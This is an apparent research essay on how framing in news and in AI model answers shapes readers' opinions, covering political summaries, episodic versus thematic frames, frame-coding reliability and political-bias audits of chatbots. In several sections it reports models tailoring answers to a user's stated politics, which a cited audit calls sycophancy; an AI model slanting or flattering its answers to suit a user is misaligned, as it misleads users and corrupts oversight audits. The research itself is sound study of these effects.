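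One group read summaries from Wikipedia, and the other three read summaries by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers instructed the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions drawn from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate.

After each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

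| Summary | Mean opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant. The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. A difference of 0.10 would result if one reader in ten moved a full point to the left and nobody else moved. The gap between the liberal and conservative versions was 0.31, which gives some idea of how far someone who controls the instructions could move opinion with accurate text.

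The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points further to the right. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have written weaker conservative summaries because the instructions conflicted with its leanings. If so, the asymmetry comes from the model and is weak evidence about how open conservatives and liberals are to framing in general.

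The default result is the most important of the three for assistants, but also the least secure. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any of them. Smaller groups could partly explain this. If the participants divided evenly by ideology and version, each comparison would involve about 320 people and would reliably detect only differences considerably larger than 0.10. However, Bayesian analyses, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, moderately favoured no effect in all three groups. The overall difference may well be real, but it needs replication.

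The experiment shows that the default summaries and Wikipedia lead to slightly different opinions, but not which of them is slanted. Wikipedia can't be assumed to be neutral, and nobody in the experiment gave an opinion without reading a summary. If people who had read nothing would have averaged 3.47, the default summaries moved readers to the left. If they would have averaged 3.57, the default summaries had no effect and Wikipedia moved its readers to the right.

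Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar's objection applies here too. Two accurate accounts of a strike can differ in their facts, order, vocabulary and ease of reading, and any of these could have produced the observed difference. To isolate emphasis, researchers could give GPT-4o the Wikipedia text and ask for a summary that uses only the facts in it, as Xu and colleagues did with their search results.

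Two events are a small sample, and both involve protesters with whom a liberal reader would probably sympathise. In additional tests, GPT-4o's default summaries also tended to have a liberal frame for other events, including anti-union protests and race riots against black Americans. The same happened when the researchers removed the instruction to act as a historian, but they did not measure how those summaries affected readers. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and its replacements could have a stronger, weaker or opposite lean.

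Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, called the effects modest in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), but said they could compound if someone often used chatbots for factual information. This is possible, but the experiment measured opinions only once, right after people read the summaries. Whether the effects compound depends on how much of the effect of one answer lasts until the next, and on whether answers about different subjects lean the same way.

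### Why history has no version to state both ways

An account of the Seattle strike can open with the shipyard workers' pay or with the mayor's warnings of revolution. An assistant could include both, but that wouldn't settle the matter the way giving both the survival rate and the death rate does. It would still have to decide which comes first, how much space each gets, and whether to mention the strikers' soup kitchens or the extra police. Giving the strikers and the mayor equal space is also a choice, and a historian who thought the threat of revolution was imaginary would find it misleading.

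The same is true of the housing bill. No reader could reasonably call it slanted to report that 90% of tenants would keep their homes and 10% would lose them. But whether an assistant should put that in the first paragraph or the sixth depends on how much displacement matters compared with rents and traffic, which supporters and opponents of the bill disagree about.

Developers can at least let people see how they made such choices. Karell contrasts Wikipedia, which emphasises openness about how people edit its entries, with chatbots, whose development is opaque. GPT-4o's summary comes with no edit history. On Wikipedia, a reader who suspects that the article on the strike plays down the soup kitchens can look through earlier versions, find out who removed mentions of them, and often read the argument that followed.

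## Single cases, general conditions and who gets the blame

An episodic account of the Seattle strike could follow one shipyard worker through the week, while a thematic one could describe wages and prices across the city. Both could be accurate, but readers might think about the worker's decisions after the first and the economy after the second. Iyengar, who named the two frames, argued that the choice between them affects whom people hold responsible for a problem, and therefore what they want done about it.

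### Iyengar's experiments

*Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs* (Iyengar, 1987) showed that people readily explain national problems and that television news can change their explanations. For *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), Iyengar recruited people from Suffolk County, New York, and gave them questionnaires before and after they watched videotaped news about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism.

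Iyengar distinguished between causal responsibility (where a problem came from) and treatment responsibility (who should relieve it). He measured both with open questions about what causes a problem and what would reduce it. For example, someone who blamed poverty on laziness, low wages and cuts to job training had named one individual cause and two social ones.

Viewers were more likely to hold the poor responsible for their poverty after watching a report about particular poor people, and more likely to point to the economy or the government after a report on poverty as a national condition. Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) collects these experiments and others on unemployment and the Iran-Contra affair. Prinz's 1992 review, also titled *Is Anyone Responsible?*, reports that episodic coverage of crime and terrorism raised support for the death penalty and military intervention.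 Episodic coverage of poverty reduced support for government programmes and made viewers more favourable to leaders who wanted to cut them.

The pattern did not hold for unemployment. Viewers mostly held society responsible for it whichever kind of report they saw, perhaps because most people already connect unemployment with the economy. Viewers also blamed a poor person more when the report showed someone black than when it showed someone white, so two episodic reports on the same problem could have different effects.

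Responsibility also affects priming. According to Prinz, the more people hold government responsible for a problem, the more they consider it when they judge politicians. A resident who thinks unemployment is the state's worst problem, but that unemployed people should try harder, has little reason to blame the governor. Iyengar (1996) concluded in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television's reliance on single cases obscures the connection between national problems and leaders' action or inaction.

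### The form of a story and the cause it names

A report on national poverty usually mentions wages, unemployment or budget cuts, whereas a report on one poor family may mention none of these. The two reports therefore differ in the causes they state as well as in whether they describe a single case or a general condition. The four sentences below, about household debt, vary these two things separately.

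| | Names a personal cause | Names a social cause |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Maria fell behind on her loans after an expensive holiday. | Maria fell behind on her loans after a hospital bill. |
| General trend | More households are borrowing to pay for holidays. | Rents have risen faster than wages. |

If the form alone mattered, both sentences about Maria would lead readers to blame her. That seems unlikely.

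Some evidence suggests that people adopt the explanations they read in the news. *To Credit or to Blame?* combined an analysis of 5,630 Dutch economic news items with a panel survey of 3,240 people in 2015. People who encountered news that blamed the government for the economy tended to blame the government for the economic crisis and to rate it more negatively. They had chosen their own news, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be.

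*Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger, 2021) reports such an experiment on job losses, with almost 6,000 respondents. Media reports often attribute factory closures to foreign competition, costly government policies, changing markets or an outside event such as the pandemic. The explanation people read affected their views on trade policy, but not their support for unemployment benefits or retraining. An assistant that attributes a user's job loss to imports might therefore change her views on tariffs, but not on what the state owes people who are out of work.

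Content can also complicate the test in the other direction. Simmons (2019) studied reactions to a police shooting, using an episodic version that highlighted the officer's excellent record and a thematic version that highlighted racial differences between the police department and the community. He expected the thematic version to produce more blame and more support for harsher punishment, but the evidence was inconclusive. Respondents' race and ideology made a clear difference.

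### Sympathy for the person shown

A single case can also make readers more sympathetic, which should reduce blame. *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* (Boukes, 2022) linked the content of Dutch news about the 2009–2015 economic crisis to a panel survey of 3,270 people. Exposure to episodic news made people blame individual citizens less, the opposite of what Iyengar found for poverty. A likely explanation is that crisis stories often show people who lost jobs or savings through no fault of their own.

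The results for politicians fit Iyengar's account better. Episodic news reduced the responsibility people assigned to political actors and thematic news increased it, although both effects occurred mainly among people with right-wing economic views. Episodic news could therefore lower blame for both citizens and politicians at once, which a survey could not have shown with a single scale from blaming individuals to blaming society.

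Emotion does not always make a single case more persuasive. In 2008, Kimberly Gross compared episodic and thematic arguments against mandatory minimum prison sentences. The episodic versions, which told stories about individuals, aroused more emotion, but the thematic versions were more persuasive overall. In a 2011 Danish experiment, Lene Aarøe found that episodic frames were stronger when readers reacted with intense emotion, and thematic frames were stronger when readers had few emotional reactions.

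Research on charity also gives reason for caution about the effect of single cases on sympathy. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl, $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger and $1.43 after reading both. The statistics seemed to weaken the effect of the story. But when Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no advantage for the single child.

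Readers' habits of explanation also matter. Matthes measured how inclined people were to explain events by someone's character, then showed them an episodic or thematic frame. The frame affected how people assigned responsibility overall, but their habit mattered only in the thematic condition. This may be because a general account leaves readers more room for their own explanation than a detailed case, which already provides one.

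Reviews have not yet established how large the effect on blame is. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found that stories were generally persuasive, but that evidence comparing them with statistics was mixed. Aarøe and her co-authors have preregistered a meta-analysis of effects on responsibility. Her call for studies, *Meta-analysis of episodic frames* (2024), asks for studies that compare stories about one to four people with either general information or no story. The choice of comparison matters because a difference in blame between episodic and thematic groups could arise if the story increases blame of individuals, if the general account reduces it, or both.

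### "Why did I lose my job?" and "why is unemployment rising?"

In 1959, the sociologist C. Wright Mills used unemployment to distinguish personal troubles from public issues. If one man in a city of 100,000 is out of work, Mills wrote, we can reasonably look at his character, his skills and his immediate opportunities. If 15 million are out of work in a nation of 50 million employees, we have to look at the economy. But each of those 15 million could ask an assistant why he lost his job.

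Suppose a furniture factory employs 120 people, and orders fall by a third because fewer people are buying homes. The factory lays off 30 workers. The managers mostly keep people who have finished a course on the new cutting machines. One of the laid-off workers had chosen not to take it. She gives an assistant these facts and asks, "Why did I lose my job?" Here are two accurate answers, each split into a sentence that gives the cause and one that gives the remedy.

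| Answer | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | "Your employer mostly kept people who had finished the machine course, and you hadn't taken it." | "You could take a similar course at a local college and apply to other factories." |
| Labour market | "Your employer laid off a quarter of its workers because orders fell by a third." | "The state could help people in your position by extending unemployment benefits and funding retraining." |

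Both causes are real: the course explains which workers lost their jobs, and the fall in orders explains how many did. Suppose 80 workers had taken the course and five of them lost their jobs, compared with 25 of the 40 who hadn't. Workers who skipped the course were ten times as likely to be laid off (62.5% against 6.25%). Yet if all 120 had taken it, the factory would still have had to lay off 30 people.

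In 1985, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the same distinction between the causes of individual cases and the causes of a disease's incidence in a population. He pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, smoking could not explain why one person got lung cancer and another didn't, even though it caused most of the cases.

A question containing "I" invites an answer about what distinguishes the user from other people, while "Why is unemployment rising?" invites one about interest rates, demand or technology. The personal answer may resemble an episodic frame even though the assistant tells no story, because the user is the single case. But Iyengar's viewers judged strangers, whereas a laid-off worker is judging herself and knows much more about the case than any television viewer.

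She may also resist the blame. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Bertram Malle found some evidence that people explain negative events, which would include losing a job, by circumstances when the events happen to them and by character when they happen to others. He found almost no such difference overall, though psychologists had long believed in one. If she rejects the answer about the course, it may have no effect on how she sees unemployed people in general. She could also accept that she should have taken the course and still blame the government for the state of the economy.

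### Blaming the economy but asking the user to solve the problem

An assistant can assign the cause of a problem to one party and the remedy to another. It could tell the worker that she lost her job because orders fell, then suggest courses and help her rewrite her CV. In 1982, Philip Brickman and colleagues described this combination as a compensatory model of helping, in which people are not to blame for a problem but are responsible for solving it. Answering her this way seems natural because it is kinder than blaming her and more practical than discussing economic policy.

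An answer of this kind still leaves the government out of the remedy. If people receive similar answers about debt, illness and childcare, they may come to see each as a problem to manage privately, even though they were never told it was their fault. This effect would be on treatment responsibility alone, so a researcher who asked only what causes these problems wouldn't detect it.

The practical advice itself is reasonable, because the worker needs an income next month and can't bring down mortgage rates. Personal advice can also make public policy more visible. If the assistant explains how to claim unemployment insurance and how many weeks it lasts, she learns what the state already does for people in her position, and perhaps where that help ends. An answer that mentions only her CV leaves this out, which also puts her at a practical disadvantage.

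### How language models explain failure

*Talent or Luck?* (2025) tests how models choose between such explanations, though not for job losses in particular. It covers three models, Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and ten kinds of situation, including education and technology. The researchers varied the gender, race, religion and nationality of the people who succeeded or failed, then looked at whether the models gave internal causes, such as effort and ability, or external ones, such as the difficulty of the task.

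The models tended to explain success by internal causes and failure by external ones, but all three gave more internal causes for failure when the researchers paired the person with someone else. This suggests that they would be lenient towards someone who had lost her job. A question that compares her with someone else, such as "Why did I lose my job when my colleague kept hers?", might lead to a harsher answer. The larger models preferred internal causes more than the smallest one did, and explanations differed by identity, most clearly between men and women. All three models are smaller and older than those behind today's leading assistants, which could lean in a different direction.

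An external cause isn't necessarily a social one. An answer that attributes the worker's situation to bad luck or a difficult job market excuses her without suggesting that any employer or government could have acted differently. Researchers comparing models with Iyengar's viewers would need to count bad luck separately from public policy.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. All four departed from the actual structure of European welfare spending in similar ways, which the paper attributes to housing and youth unemployment being more prominent in public debate than pensions and routine healthcare. Only Claude adapted its budget noticeably to the country. The models readily assigned remedies to the state when the task required it, so their answers to a laid-off worker may depend more on how she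 phrases her question than on any consistent tendency to favour one source of help.

Neither study measured what users believe after reading such explanations. The idea that an assistant's advice affects its users' views on blame is therefore inferred from research on news, which gives mixed results. Unemployment may also be an unusually hard topic on which to find an effect, because Iyengar's viewers blamed society under both frames. An effect seems more plausible for personal debt or obesity, where people more often disagree about how much the individual is at fault. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people with debts to receive either budgeting advice alone or the same advice with a paragraph on rents and wages, then asking them a week later what causes debt and who should do something about it.

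## Measuring frames in assistant answers

The worker laid off by the furniture factory could get an answer about the machine course or one about falling orders. To find out which kind assistants usually give, researchers have to count frames. They need a definition of each frame, rules for recognising it in a text, and evidence that other people following the rules would get much the same count.

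### Four functions and fourteen categories

Entman's definition of framing is a good starting point because it lists four functions of a frame. A coder (the person or program that labels the text) can treat each function as a question.

| Function | Question for the coder | Example from an answer about the housing bill |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | What is wrong? | "Rents near the stations have risen by a third." |
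| Diagnose causes | Who or what caused it? | "Building rules have kept new flats out." |
| Judge | Who or what is right or wrong? | "It is unfair that nurses can't afford to live near the hospital." |
| Recommend | What should happen next? | "The state should allow taller buildings." |

A frame can be measured as a combination of problem, cause and remedy that recurs across many answers, for example high rents blamed on restrictive rules, with more building as the remedy. Coding these parts separately reveals mixed answers, such as one that blames the economy for a job loss but leaves the remedy to the worker.

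A frame defined this way fits only one issue. *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2014) proposed 14 general categories for comparing issues, including economics, morality, fairness and equality, health and safety, and quality of life, plus an "other" category. More specific frames fit inside these. For example, the argument that courts sometimes condemn innocent people belongs under fairness and equality. Coders applied the categories to about 9,500 American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage, and needed "other" as the main category for at most 1.5% of the articles on any issue. This work led to a collection of labelled news articles, which Card, Boydstun and colleagues presented in *The Media Frames Corpus* (2015).

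General categories lose detail, since "economic" covers both a tenant's rent and a developer's profit. They also don't record direction, so Boydstun and colleagues had coders mark tone separately. In the weighted sum, the category identifies the consideration and the tone gives the sign of its value. Tone depends on point of view, so the researchers counted an immigration story as positive if it would please immigrants' advocates. Coders of answers about the housing bill would need a similar rule, because a sentence about six-storey buildings could please tenants and annoy neighbors.

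### From questions to counts

An audit also needs questions that people would actually ask. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started with 1.77 million opening messages from chatbot users and used GPT-4 to find those asking for help writing about a political issue. Annotators replaced the issue with a blank and removed any slant, but kept everything else, including spelling mistakes ("write me a poeem about"). *IssueBench* combines the resulting 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, to make about 2.49 million prompts.

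Each model answered every prompt five times, because its answers to the same prompt can vary. With 1,000 templates, that made 5,000 answers per model on each neutrally worded issue. GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its answers on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 69 issues and favourable or unfavourable on the other 111. Someone who asks for a blog post may want it to take a side, so a model could be more even-handed when people ask it for information.

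The next step is to divide the answers into units. If an answer has nine sentences about rents and one about displaced tenants, a coder who labels whole answers will record both frames as present, while one who labels sentences will record a ratio of nine to one, which is much closer to what a reader sees. Even a single sentence may contain several frames. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026), a study of how English and German news frames time, found more than one temporal frame in 562 of the 2,365 sentences that had any.

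Once the coding is finished, researchers need a baseline to compare it with. An assistant that warns about costs in most of its housing answers may do the same on every subject. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, faced this problem with news. They used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI, and found cautionary morals 15.1 percentage points more common in North American outlets than in Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. But North American articles on other subjects were unusually negative too. When they adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap fell to 5.0 points. The adjustment may remove too much, because a warning is almost bound to sound negative.

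### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders read 100 answers and agree on 85 of them about whether a frame is present. If each finds the frame in about half the answers, they would agree on about 50 even by guessing. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7

Researchers often treat a kappa above 0.6 as reasonably reliable. The same 85% agreement can be much less impressive if the frame is rare.

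| | Common frame | Rare frame |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders find it | 43 | 3 |
| Only the first coder finds it | 7 | 7 |
| Only the second coder finds it | 8 | 8 |
| Neither finds it | 42 | 82 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.20 |

In the second column, the coders agreed mostly on answers in which no coder saw the frame. Of the 18 answers in which at least one coder saw it, they agreed on three.

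A high kappa shows that coders agree, but they may be making the same mistake. If both assume that any mention of developers is hostile, they will agree and misread the answers. Jörg Matthes and Matthias Kohring call the result "coder frames", because it reflects the coders' own ideas more than the text.

### People, topic models, classifiers and language models

*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Hasegawa Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of coding frames in American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers read 100 articles and developed seven frames, such as sexual stigma, racial disparities and public health failure. They then labelled 100 articles for all seven, discussed their disagreements and labelled them again. One researcher's final labels served as the answer key. The table shows averages across the seven frames.

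| Coder | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers, first round | 86% | 0.57 |
| The two researchers, second round | 95% | 0.84 |
| Naïve Bayes, a trained classifier that ignores word order | 83% | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa, a trained classifier that uses context | 86% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given instructions only | 81% | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, given instructions only | 80% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given instructions only | 87% | 0.63 |

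The agreement column is nearly useless here because the average frame appeared in 20% of articles. A coder who never marked a frame would have agreed with the key 80% of the time and had a kappa of zero. Naïve Bayes beat Llama on agreement but did much worse on kappa.

Kunjar and colleagues conclude that manual coding was the most reliable method. Their second-round figure somewhat overstates how reliable people are, because the two researchers had discussed their disagreements and one of them had written the key. In the first round, they agreed with each other slightly less than Claude agreed with the key. But attempts to give a language model a similar benefit, through extra training or human feedback, did not produce the same improvement.

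The best method also depended on the frame. Claude's kappa was 0.95 for racial disparities and the debate over the name "monkeypox", but only 0.42 for epidemic preparedness, a frame the researchers had also found difficult at first. DeBERTa did better than Claude on preparedness and sexual stigma, the two most common frames in the 400 articles used to train it. Even Naïve Bayes outperformed the language models at the simpler task of deciding whether an article was mainly about mpox.

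Topic models group texts that use similar words and don't need labelled examples. The topic model in this study produced groups that overlapped with four of the seven frames, but identified each only by a list of keywords. A list containing "rent", "tenant" and "landlord" shows that an answer is about renting but not whom it blames. Topic models are therefore more useful for tracing an agenda of issues than for coding Entman's four functions.

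Other recent results are no better. In *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, language models given only instructions found most of the real cases (high recall), but many of the sentences they marked didn't contain the frame (low precision). Trained models were more balanced. *What Media Frames Reveal About Stance* (2025) tested frame detection in climate memes, where a version of Mistral shown three examples was right about 64% of the time. Accuracy can also fall when researchers apply a classifier to a new setting. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) notes such a drop in earlier research and says it is unclear whether the frames fail to carry over or merely occur in different proportions. A classifier trained on newspapers could have the same trouble with chatbot answers, so an audit needs a hand-coded sample of the assistant's own answers.

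### How the choice of coder can change the finding

A coder who classifies 90% of answers correctly can still produce a difference between groups that doesn't exist. Suppose an assistant stresses cost in 20% of its answers to tenants and 20% of its answers to homeowners. A language model codes the answers and correctly marks 90% of those that stress cost in each group. It also wrongly marks 5% of the remaining answers to tenants and 15% of those to homeowners, perhaps because answers to homeowners mention house prices more often. The model will therefore find the cost frame in 22% of answers to tenants and 30% of answers to homeowners.

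Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Labels from the most capable models led to a different conclusion from the human labels about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models did so about half the time. For tasks involving frames or ideology, the rate exceeded 65% with some models.

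These are accidental errors by researchers who choose a reasonable model and prompt. A dishonest researcher could try several combinations and report the most convenient result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one of the combinations tested produced a false one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. Baumann and colleagues call both the accidental and the deliberate errors "LLM hacking".

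The risk of a wrong conclusion approached 70% for results near the usual threshold for significance, where a different sample of human labels might also have changed the outcome. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are no longer current. Still, no kind of prompt reliably reduced that risk, and the models did not do better on tasks where human coders agreed more.

When researchers used 100 human labels and no model labels, they found a nonexistent difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they pooled human and model labels without a correction. A small sample will miss many real differences, though, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. Piper and Pearman reduced their dependence on any one prompt or model by drawing a prompt at random from eight versions for each article and using two models. Researchers can also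 publish their choice of model and prompt before seeing the results.

### When one model judges another

Using a language model to code another model's answers is partly circular. If both learned from similar text, the judge may regard the other's habits as normal. Let s be how far an answer leans to the left and j the point that the judge considers neutral. The measured lean is

m = s − j

A judge model whose neutral point is +0.3 will rate an answer at +0.3 as neutral. Using a judge from another company may not help, because Röttger and colleagues found very similar leanings in models from four families. They used Llama 3.1 70B to score answers from eight models, including itself. They first checked it against 500 human-labelled answers, and it almost never confused a favourable answer with an unfavourable one.

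In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that left-leaning models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. An auditor can't safely infer from a judge model's political leaning which way it will err, and has to compare its labels with human ones separately for left-leaning and right-leaning text.

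People can also judge the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans of answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Bias in model judges is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But these ratings measure perceived slant rather than emphasis. Readers may consider an accurate statement slanted, and an overall rating does not show which part of the answer they objected to.

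### Questions that differ in one detail

If an auditor asks the same question twice and changes only the user's party, the judge's neutral point drops out of the comparison:

m₁ − m₂ = (s₁ − j) − (s₂ − j) = s₁ − s₂

Comparing two sets of answers works only if the judge treats both alike. An answer that begins "As a Republican, you may be concerned about…" reveals the user's group to the judge, so the auditor should remove such phrases before coding.

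Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models multiple-choice questions from political surveys and varied only how the person asking described themselves. When the person gave no description, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose to 85–93% for a progressive Democrat, a smaller change partly because the share was already high.

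When a question came without a description of the person asking, the models apparently still assumed a particular kind of person. When the researchers asked who that person was likely to be, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models usually predicted that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that standard audits therefore measure a model's reaction to an imagined auditor as well as its own leanings. The models could also have read the conservative introduction, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as a request for a conservative answer, which would exaggerate the effect.

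Multiple-choice questions record an assistant's position, but to study emphasis, auditors need full answers and a separate score for each consideration. The invented results below cover one consideration, displaced tenants, in answers to 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans who asked the same question about the housing bill.

| Score | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mention: share of answers that include tenants | 80% | 79% |
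| Order: average position among the points made | 2nd | 5th |
| Length: share of the words | 18% | 6% |
| Tone, from −1 to +1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

An audit that counted only mentions, or measured only tone, would find no meaningful difference, and combining the scores could also hide the difference. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports an audit by Forum AI in which answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of all the answers must have failed on bias or source selection without a factual error, but the combined figure doesn't show how many failed on each.

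Reliable comparisons also need a lot of answers. If a frame appears in 50% of one group's answers and 40% of the other's, an auditor needs about 390 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Spreading these over many questions is better than asking one question 390 times, which would show only how the assistant responds to that wording.

### The Washington Post's test

In 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions about subjects such as taxes, health care and the death penalty. It classified each short answer as containing only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results.

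| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude in 57%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but still gave more left-leaning than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, which Gab markets as conservative, leaned left far more often than right. The percentages are consistent with 30 answers per model. If so, Claude and Grok differ by only one answer, so their order means little, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

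The test gives a reasonable indication of which arguments a model makes in a short answer, and all six models faced the same task. But the share of one-sided answers depends heavily on their length. For example, a model might draw 70% of its arguments from the left and 30% from the right, choosing each one independently.

| Arguments in the answer | Only left | Both | Only right |
|---|---|---|---|
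| One | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Two | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Five | 17% | 83% | Under 1% |

The model's leaning is the same in every row, but its short answers look one-sided and its long ones look mostly balanced. A user who gets five paragraphs from ChatGPT may therefore see more of the other side than the Post's figure for GPT-5.5 suggests. The "both" category can make answers look more balanced than they are, because it would include a reply with nine sentences for one side and one for the other. Gemini's 93% means that it usually mentions both sides, but the figure doesn't measure how much space or prominence it gives each.

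The categories also rely on a judgement about what a balanced answer should contain. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. The test counts this as balance, though many people would not want an assistant to offer such an argument. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model might leave out an argument because it is false or abhorrent.

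### From the text to the reader

The Post's test measured answers and, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* points out, provides no evidence about how anyone votes. More careful coding of frames has the same limit. A frame in the fifth paragraph has no effect on someone who stops after the second, and a reader who already knows about displaced tenants may not give them more weight after reading about them again.

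Even when the frames in a source match its audience's opinions, the frames may not have shaped those opinions. Boydstun and colleagues compared the tone of immigration news with public attitudes from 1990 to 2011. The two seemed to move together, but attitudes appeared to change first. The researchers had too few stories to draw a conclusion.

Clearly different frames do not always lead to different opinions. Coders could easily have distinguished Iyengar's episodic reports on unemployment from his thematic ones, but viewers mostly held society responsible for unemployment after watching either kind.

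## When distrust, knowledge and opposing frames weaken the effect

A frame can fail to change opinions even when researchers can clearly identify it in a text. Readers may distrust the source, hold views too firm to change, or hear the opposing frame from someone else. Researchers found these limits by studying newspapers and campaigns, where readers know whose message they are getting and opponents usually reply. But an assistant's answer has no author to look up, and opponents rarely see it.

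### Trusted and distrusted sources

James Druckman ran the classic test of source credibility in *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001). Participants read one of two versions of an article about a Klan rally, one stressing free speech and the other public safety. The frame changed their opinions when the article appeared to come from the *New York Times*, but not when it appeared to come from the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. Similarly, framed statements about government help for the poor changed opinions when he attributed them to Colin Powell, a retired general, but not to the talk-show host Jerry Springer.

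One explanation is that readers treat a source's emphasis as advice about what matters, and take advice only from someone they consider knowledgeable and honest. Suppose a reader gives a consideration the weight w and the text implies that it deserves the weight f. If c is the source's credibility, from 0 to 1, her new weight is

w′ = w + c(f − w)

The rent-heavy answer about the housing bill moves an undecided resident from 0 to +1.35 if it has full credibility and to about +0.68 if it has half. If it has no credibility, she stays at 0.

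The source mattered in other experiments too. *Investigating the Limits of Framing Effects* reports that a more credible media source strengthened a frame's effect in an online experiment around the 2013 German election. Shared ideology can also make a source credible, as it did in the Klan rally experiments in *Who Said What?*.

An assistant usually declares no ideology, so users have to infer one from its answers. If it accommodates their views, as several audits have found, it may seem to be on their side. Distrust would then least protect the users whose views the assistant mirrors most closely.

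### A warning about ChatGPT's politics

No study seems to have compared framing by trusted and distrusted assistants, as has been done with newspapers, but one experiment tested how distrust affects persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

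Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group saw no message and another read a general notice that AI systems may be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning, along with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

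Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message, and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, so the details about Altman may have added little. The general notice had no detectable effect. Complete reversals of opinion fell from 34.4% of people with no message to 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

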